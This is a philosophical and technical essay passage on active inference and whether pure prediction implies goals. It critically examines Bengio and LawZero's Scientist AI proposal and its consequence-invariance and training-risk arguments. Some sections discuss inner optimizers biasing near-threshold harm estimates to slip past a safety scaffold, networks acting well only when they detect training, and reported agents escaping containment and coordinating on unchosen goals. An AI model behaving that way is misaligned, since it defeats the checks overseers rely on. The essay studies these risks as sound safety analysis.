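If a system only minimised surprise, one would expect it to find an empty, dark room and stay there. Suppose the room is always dark, while a garden has eight equally probable sights. By the system's own predictions, its expected surprise is 0 in the room and ln 8, or about 2.08, in the garden.

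Friston, Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's model. A creature that expects to be well fed and surrounded by varied sights would find the dark room very surprising. If its model assigns darkness a probability of 0.04 and each garden sight 0.12, its expected surprise is 3.22 in the room and 2.12 in the garden, so it leaves the room.

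*Math for AI safety* lists the information term as another standard answer, but this term alone doesn't always make the creature leave. Suppose g is the creature's own forecast for each place, and each garden sight fully reveals the hidden state. The garden then provides 2.08 units of information, which exactly cancels its expected surprise, and the two places tie at 0. If g instead gives all nine sights the same probability, the garden wins with the lower score, 0.12 to 2.20. The result therefore still depends on a goal distribution separate from the forecast.

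The 2012 answer works, but the 0.04 is an odd prediction. A pure updater that spent a week in the dark room would come to expect darkness there and then have no reason to leave. The creature leaves only if it keeps expecting food and varied sights despite the evidence.

Kulveit says the literature calls such expectations "fixed priors", a term he considers very unfortunate. His example is body temperature. When it drops, the brain doesn't simply learn to expect a lower one, so the prediction error remains until the person acts to correct it. He guesses that evolution built control systems for temperature and food long before it built large brains, and later connected a general predictor to them.

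Even a very strong ordinary prior would not drive action indefinitely. Suppose a creature treats its temperature as constant and has a prior of 37°C that carries as much weight as 99 readings. One reading of 35°C moves its estimate only to 36.98°C, but after 99 such readings the estimate is 36°C, and further readings keep moving it towards 35°C. For the prior to keep driving action, something has to exempt it from conditionalisation.

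Kulveit's account of muscles is the best case for the view that action needs little extra machinery. It starts with muscles that can't contract and only report their position. The brain predicts a contraction of 0.75, the muscle reports 0.6, and the brain corrects its prediction, as it would with input from an eye. If the muscle is then changed to contract a little whenever it falls short of the prediction, the prediction becomes a command, although nothing deep in the brain has changed. This seems right, but it also means that the change in the muscle made the prediction a command, rather than anything in the prediction itself.

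### Klein's objection and the return of desire

The philosopher Colin Klein objects that predictions alone don't motivate anything. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) reports a further problem he raises about learning. Suppose a creature drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist evidence, or a long period of thirst would persuade the creature that it doesn't drink. But it also has to change when the creature learns that the water is contaminated. Adding "unless the water is contaminated" would handle this case, but the creature would need a practically endless list of such exceptions. A creature whose desires are separate from its beliefs can come to want the contaminated water less, without changing its beliefs about anything else.

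Clark replies that desires are predictions of what we would observe if we acted, and that their precision, or how much weight the brain gives them, determines how strongly they move us. Junker and colleagues answer that something must set the precision appropriately for each situation. If the person does so at will, the explanation relies on the agency it was supposed to explain.

They argue that the literature contains two theories. In the "optimistic" theory, the agent has only predictions, some of which favour good outcomes and resist revision. In the "preference" theory, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent chooses policies by expected free energy. The standard models of the preference theory use three tables: A stores what each state looks like, B stores how actions change states, and C stores preferred outcomes.

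Suppose C favours red over blue, and the agent explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It updates A and correctly expects to see blue everywhere, but C still favours red. The agent believes one thing and wants another, as people do in the Humean theory of motivation. Some advocates of active inference call the contents of C "prior beliefs". Junker and colleagues reply that Bayesians use "belief" for any probability distribution, and that C has the role of a desire because it guides action rather than tracking the environment.

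One could try to remove this difference by updating C on experience as well. In a 2021 proposal by Sajid and others, an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in an Italian restaurant. It gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and ends up eating it every night. In simulations by Sajid and others, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek out obstacles.

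Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. It can include only beliefs and struggle to explain how we learn what is worth wanting, or it can reintroduce desires and explain more of what agents do. Neither option describes a pure updater, because the optimistic theory exempts some credences from conditionalisation and the preference theory adds a table that conditionalisation doesn't change.

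Some defenders appeal to the free energy principle, which holds that anything that maintains itself over time minimises free energy, or appears to. On one reading, the principle leaves no room for goals or desires. Junker and colleagues point out a weaker reading, on which we can merely describe such systems as if they minimise free energy. That description would fit rocks, oil drops and people, and the people could still have desires.

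### Lewis's result

In papers from 1988 and 1996, David Lewis argued more formally that beliefs and desires are distinct. He opposed the view that wanting something to a certain degree is just believing, to the same degree, that it would be good.

Let H be "the heating is on" and G* be "it is good that the heating is on". On the view Lewis attacked, the value someone assigns to H always equals her credence in G*. Jeffrey's version of decision theory calculates the value of H on the supposition that H is true, so learning H doesn't change that value. So if the view is right, learning H must never change her credence in G*.

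Now suppose her credences are 0.5 in H and 0.6 in G*, and that they are independent, as this requires. She then learns that at least one of the two is true, which had a probability of 0.8. Her credence in G* rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But conditional on H it is still 0.6, because H already guarantees that at least one is true. If she now learns H, her credence in G* falls from 0.75 to 0.6, while the value of H stays the same. The two numbers therefore can't be equal both before and after she learns H. (This is a simplified version of the proof, and it doesn't apply to some extreme credences.)

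The result leaves open whether beliefs about what is good can *cause* desires. It also depends on Jeffrey's way of calculating value, so someone who values acts by their causal effects can hold that learning H sometimes changes H's value.

Active inference instead equates wanting warmth with *predicting* it. If the prediction is an ordinary credence, similar reasoning refutes this even faster. Learning that the room is warm raises that credence to 1 but doesn't change how much warmth is worth, so the credence and the value could be equal only for someone who was certain of warmth from the start. The optimistic theory avoids this problem by fixing its predictions. The preference theory avoids it because observations don't alter g, which fits Lewis's own conclusion, as Junker and colleagues quote it, that "Any values can go with any credences."

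### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An updater with credences about its own actions also has to decide what to learn from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that the obvious answer is wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. A system models an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box.

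When the system watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But suppose it now imitates the expert by picking a box at random according to its prediction of what the expert would do. If it conditions on this choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the system's own actions as interventions. In causal models, an intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. The system picked box 1 without knowing where the prize was, so the choice carries no information about the prize, and the system's credence should stay at 1/2. It can still learn from what it finds in the box.

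*Shaking the foundations* also includes a simulation with five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts with a credence of 0.2 that machine 3 is the best, plays it and wins nothing. Its credence in machine 3 rises to 0.33 if it counts its own choice as evidence, but falls to 0.08 if it treats the choice as an intervention.

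In one of the three runs where the system treated its choices as evidence, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with interventions, it played machine 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows that treating choices as evidence tends to get the system stuck because it treats its own habits as expert advice.

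The same problem affects planning as inference. Suppose the system with the heaters learns from householders who can see the window and use the weak heater when it is shut and the strong one when it is open. In these data, the room is warm 60% of the time with the weak heater and 80% of the time with the strong one. Conditioning on a warm room then gives the strong heater a probability of only 0.57, instead of the 0.75 it would get if the system accounted for the window. Ortega and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a goal doesn't work in general. They regard choosing the goal as an action too, so treating that choice as an observation misleads the system about hidden facts, as it did when the system took its goal of a warm room as evidence that the window was shut.

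These errors really come from the model, not Bayes' rule. In the model, whoever opens a box knows where the prize is, which is false of the imitator. If the imitator conditioned on "I picked box 1 at random", its probability that the prize is there would stay at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues make nearly the same point when they recommend treating an action and its intervened version as different symbols. But the system then needs information about which events are its own outputs and what causes what, and Bayes' rule doesn't provide it. The causal information matters because if opening a box *made* the prize appear in it, for example, the choice would determine where the prize was.

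Some would keep the link in some cases. Meulemans and colleagues' identical copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. They would defect if they treated their choices as interventions. The two cases may call for different treatment because the imitator's choice has no connection with the prize, while the copies run the same program.

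Kulveit and his co-authors expect a system that only predicts to be unstable when its outputs return to it as input, and to become more like an agent with a model of itself. Kulveit compares such a system to someone watching the feeds from hundreds of security cameras, who can find out which figure on the screens is her by waving a hand. This is a conjecture about language models, which learn mostly from text they didn't influence.

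The newspaper example is a reason for doubt, because feedback from the updater's own forecasts led it to a self-fulfilling forecast but gave it no goal. Kulveit himself says that training on text alone gives a model nothing equivalent to the fixed prior for body temperature, though he thinks later training may hold some of its beliefs fixed.

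## Scientist AI: a system designed to predict without goals

Some AI researchers have based a design on the claim that prediction needs no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a very capable system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without wanting anything. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that has since developed the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand and predict the world, with an agent, which tries to change it to get what it wants.

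The proposal responds to a worry that either stage of current training could give an AI system goals that nobody chose. Developers first train the system to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people approve of. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio mentions recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

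### Theories and answers

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories, written in ordinary or formal language. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, and shorter theories have higher priors, as in Solomonoff induction. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. For the coin after one head, this average is 0.62, whereas using only the best theory would give 0.8.

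There are far too many theories to do this exactly, so neural networks would approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues suggest training them with GFlowNets, a family of methods that teach a network to generate things at rates proportional to a given score. Here the score is prior times likelihood, which for the coin after a head is 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267. A simple objective of this kind gives each generated theory h the penalty

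(ln[Z × q(h)] − ln[prior × likelihood])²,

where q(h) is the rate at which the network generates h, and Z is its estimate of the total score. If it generates all three theories equally often and Z is 0.5, the penalties are 0.84, 0 and 0.22. They are all zero only when the rates are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the objective has a single best solution, which is the posterior.

The world model can also produce invented examples for training the inference machine. More computing power should therefore bring the machine's answers closer to the same posterior, even without new data. So far, researchers have tried such methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions.

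### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as varying in degree with a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it). A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have few affordances and no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the design principle as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds.

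The reasons they give line up well with the premises of the original argument.

| Reason for calling the system non-agentic | Premise it supports |
|---|---|
| It weights theories by simplicity and fit, and keeps no memory between questions | An updater multiplies, rescales and does nothing else |
| Training never rewards an answer for its effects | No step compares outcomes by how good they are |
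| Every consistent question has one correct probability | No step considers alternative outputs |
| Dangerous agency requires goal-directedness | Only a system that selects outputs for their effects is trying to do anything |

Scientist AI's lack of memory does less to rule out goals than it may seem. Bengio and colleagues say that a goal requires a persistent state to track it. But a chess program with no memory of earlier moves still plays to win, because the goal of winning is written into its code. A neural network's weights persist between questions, just as that code persists between moves.

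The correct answer is unique except when a question assumes something to which the system gives zero probability. The conditional probability is then 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. (The interpretations of the coin counter had the same loophole.) Bengio and colleagues want to exclude such questions because a hidden agent could choose its answers to influence people.

Their definition of goal-directedness also differs from the informal one. They say that a goal-directed agent breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. Ordinary training doesn't give it a preference, but counting one class twice as heavily does. If a coin lands heads 62% of the time, a program trained with double weight on heads would report a 0.765 probability of heads.

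But the double weight only doubles the odds of heads, and a different prior could do the same. Neither program chooses its report for the effects the report would have. Whether a system has broken a symmetry therefore depends on which prior counts as neutral, and somebody has to choose that prior before the system starts.

### Changes to the design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal a mathematical form and changes several parts of it. A network called the Predictor now estimates the posterior probability of any statement. Another component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities.

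The largest change is that, before training, a separate process would label nearly every text in the data as something somebody said. If the coin's owner writes "this coin is fair", the label records that the owner wrote it, and the Explainer must include the coin's fairness as one possible cause. Suppose the owner would write it with probability 0.9 if the coin is fair and 0.7 if it isn't. The labelled sentence then raises the credence in fairness from 0.333 to 0.391, whereas treating the sentence as a fact would raise it to 1. A sentence like "I don't want anyone to switch me off" likewise becomes evidence about its author, and the network has no reason to adopt the wish. The 2026 paper states what this labelling must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm.

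The designers have also changed how the system accounts for the influence of its own answers. In 2025 they suggested asking it about an imaginary world in which its answers have no influence. Critics objected that such answers would be less accurate about the real world, where people read them. Bengio and colleagues now treat the release of a forecast as an intervention, so one can ask how probable a bank failure is if a newspaper prints a forecast of 0.3. Separate code, called the scaffold, then selects the forecast to release. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the selection may depend on which is expected to do less harm. The scaffold therefore selects outputs for their effects, as the designers intend, but it does so by explicit rules that people can check.

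### Training without rewards for consequences

The Predictor is supposed to be "disinterested". Training can penalise it when its predictions about the future differ from the posterior, but never for what its predictions cause. To achieve this, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective in two. One part fits explanations to past data. The other trains predictions about the future to follow from those explanations, and uses the stop-gradients that Demski discussed to prevent any correction from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this method meets their formal requirement.

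That requirement uses a property called consequence invariance. Imagine relabelling possible futures so that each swaps places with an equally probable one, while the past stays the same. If σ stands for the relabelling, a consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question it can answer in both forms. Suppose everybody knows that a coin is fair. Swapping heads and tails in future tosses leaves all the prior probabilities unchanged, so a predictor that gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 fails the test. The exact posterior always passes, because it is a ratio of prior probabilities and the relabelling changes neither of them.

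An example in the 2026 paper shows how much this excludes. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. It moves right with whatever probability the system announces, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in that range is correct. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed.) A system with the goal of getting the counter to 5 could announce 0.75 whenever the counter was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. Because left and right are symmetrical here, invariance requires the forecast at −3 to be one minus the forecast at 3. This system announces 0.75 at both, so it violates invariance.

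The test does not exclude a system that steers towards 0. Such a system could forecast 0.75 to the left of 0, 0.25 to the right and 0.5 at 0, which satisfies the symmetry. In the long run, the counter would spend 78% of its time within one step of 0. With a constant forecast of 0.5, it would be about 80 steps from 0 on average after 10,000 steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not protect against this kind of target.

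The exact posterior in this example is 0.5 everywhere, because it averages over all the forecasts the system might announce. The posterior therefore has the property, but so does something that behaves like a thermostat set to 0, so passing the test does not show that a predictor has no goal. Whether a predictor passes also depends on the prior, as the paper notes, because the prior determines which futures count as equally probable.

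LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the Predictor has "a single overarching aim", which is to model the world accurately. The rule against rewarding the consequences of its predictions suggests that the designers mean a standard for judging those predictions rather than a goal for the Predictor to pursue.

### From the posterior to a trained network

A real Predictor would only approximate the posterior, and its training penalty can be a misleading measure of how close the approximation is. Suppose the coin's theory generator has never tried the 0.8 hypothesis. It could generate the other two at rates of 0.286 and 0.714, with a Z of 0.233, and every theory it tried would have a penalty of zero. The Predictor's credence in another head would then be 0.41 instead of 0.62. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where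 the only way to be sure of having found them all is to visit every spot.

This is an ordinary mistake and doesn't require a goal. A more serious problem would arise if training produced an "inner optimizer", a part of the network that searches for outputs that achieve some goal. The original argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the steps of an exact update. A network learns its own method of reaching similar probabilities, and that method might involve planning.

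Because there is a unique correct answer, an inner optimizer would have no choice of outputs if the network always gave exactly the posterior. If the network only approximates the posterior, the inner optimizer has some choice. Suppose the scaffold blocks any action whose predicted chance of serious harm is 1% or more, and the posterior for some action is 1.2%. If errors of half a percentage point are normal, 0.8% and 1.6% are equally good approximations, but only 0.8% lets the action through, and an inner optimizer could favour whichever error suited its goals.

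Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained Predictor may not be consequence-invariant, and that it almost certainly won't be when training starts. They argue instead that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Their theorem sorts Predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. Then

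probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The designers say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

The designers expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the Predictor checks a chatbot's replies to 100 users, and all of them would be harmed only if it misjudged 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The designers say that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

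However, that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent, which seems unlikely to hold. A network that had learned to underrate one kind of harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one random Predictor in a million had this bias, R would be at least one in a million, however many replies the harm required. An inner optimizer would also give the errors a shared cause, because one goal can coordinate any number of outputs.

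The case for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to think that training wouldn't specifically select for them, but the designers allow that dangerous Predictors might share a feature that training does select for, such as capability. Wei Dai raised this kind of objection to Demski, about networks that plan to reduce their measured error.

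Even with a small C and R, the theorem would not show that the network has no goals, because it classifies Predictors by how much harm their answers would do, whatever the cause. A network that exaggerated the chance of rain to get people to carry umbrellas would have a goal but wouldn't count as dangerous. The theorem could also classify a network with no goal as dangerous if its mistakes happened to combine to cause harm.

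The 2026 paper does not rule out an inner optimizer that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. The designers reply that it would have to reveal itself in the explanations or make the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare. They also propose testing the theory by training many networks from different random starting points and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. LawZero has also published a discussion of whether a network could tell that it was in training from the kind of noise its developers add, regardless of the data. If it could, a planner might behave well only during training.

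A network whose answers are close to the Bayesian posterior might still have goals, even if the posterior has none. The designers plausibly argue that their training would make a network less likely to develop goals than current methods do. This argument is useful, but it concerns only how likely goals are to develop, so it is weaker than the argument that an exact updater has none.

### Who acts on the answers

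Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to repair the heating by Friday. She asks the Predictor how probable a repair is if she phones, writes or visits. It gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, so she visits. If she had wanted the heating to stay broken, perhaps as a reason to end her lease, the same probabilities would have led her to phone. Her goal determines her choice but doesn't affect the Predictor's estimates, so she is the agent and the Predictor is a tool.

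Suppose a short program replaces the Predictor's human user. It lists possible acts, queries the Predictor about each, carries out the one with the highest probability and adds the result to its next query. The growing list of results gives the combined system a memory, although the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, intentionally or not. The 2026 paper likewise says that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't.

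In this case it makes most sense to call the program and the Predictor together the agent. The Predictor only supplies numbers, and the program only picks the largest. Selecting acts for their effects takes both, just as the chess program needs both its search and its scores. The tenant is different because, if the Predictor broke down, she would still want the heating repaired and could still try to arrange it.

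*AI Safety* (2026) describes a system whose roles are more divided. In its example, a scaffold with its own agency proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer compares the forecasts with fixed safety limits before allowing the installation. The proposal comes from the scaffold, so the Predictor doesn't have to be an agent for the system to act.

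It is harder to say who the agent is when the tenant asks for a complete plan. She can't list every possible plan, so the system has to search for one. Suppose it gives her 20 steps, and she follows the twelfth, writing to the landlord's insurer, without knowing why. She supplied the goal, but the system chose that step by searching through plans and comparing their effects.

Bengio and colleagues concede that asking the Predictor for plans may introduce a degree of agency. Even though nobody has given the system a reward, such requests could also bring back instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any end. One could conclude that the Predictor is an agent whenever someone asks it for a plan.

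That depends on why it gives the plan it does. If it reports the plan most likely to succeed because that is the correct answer, it is like the updater that runs a chess program to predict a move. The search selects a plan for its effect on the heating, but the Predictor would report the same plan even if reporting it made the repair less likely. This assumes the answer is about what happens if the tenant follows the plan, not what happens if she reads it. The search also takes its goal from the question, so a tenant who asked how to keep the heating broken would get a different plan. We can reasonably say that the tenant and the system together pursue the repair, and that the system contains a planner but has no interest of its own in the heating.

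The 2025 proposal also includes a component that would choose experiments without needing a goal from the user. Developers would train it to propose experiments with higher expected information gain more often. If it chose in proportion to that gain, it would read the coin's label 83% of the time and toss the coin 17% of the time. Bengio and colleagues present this component as evidence that science can proceed without agents, since people would carry out the experiments.

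But training would reward this component for what its proposals are expected to reveal, and the designers exclude this kind of reward for consequences from the Predictor's training. The component therefore has a goal, like the oracle's routine for choosing observations, even if all the comparing happens during training. The formal case made in 2026 covers only the Predictor. LawZero says that this case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, and that it is currently researching such extensions.
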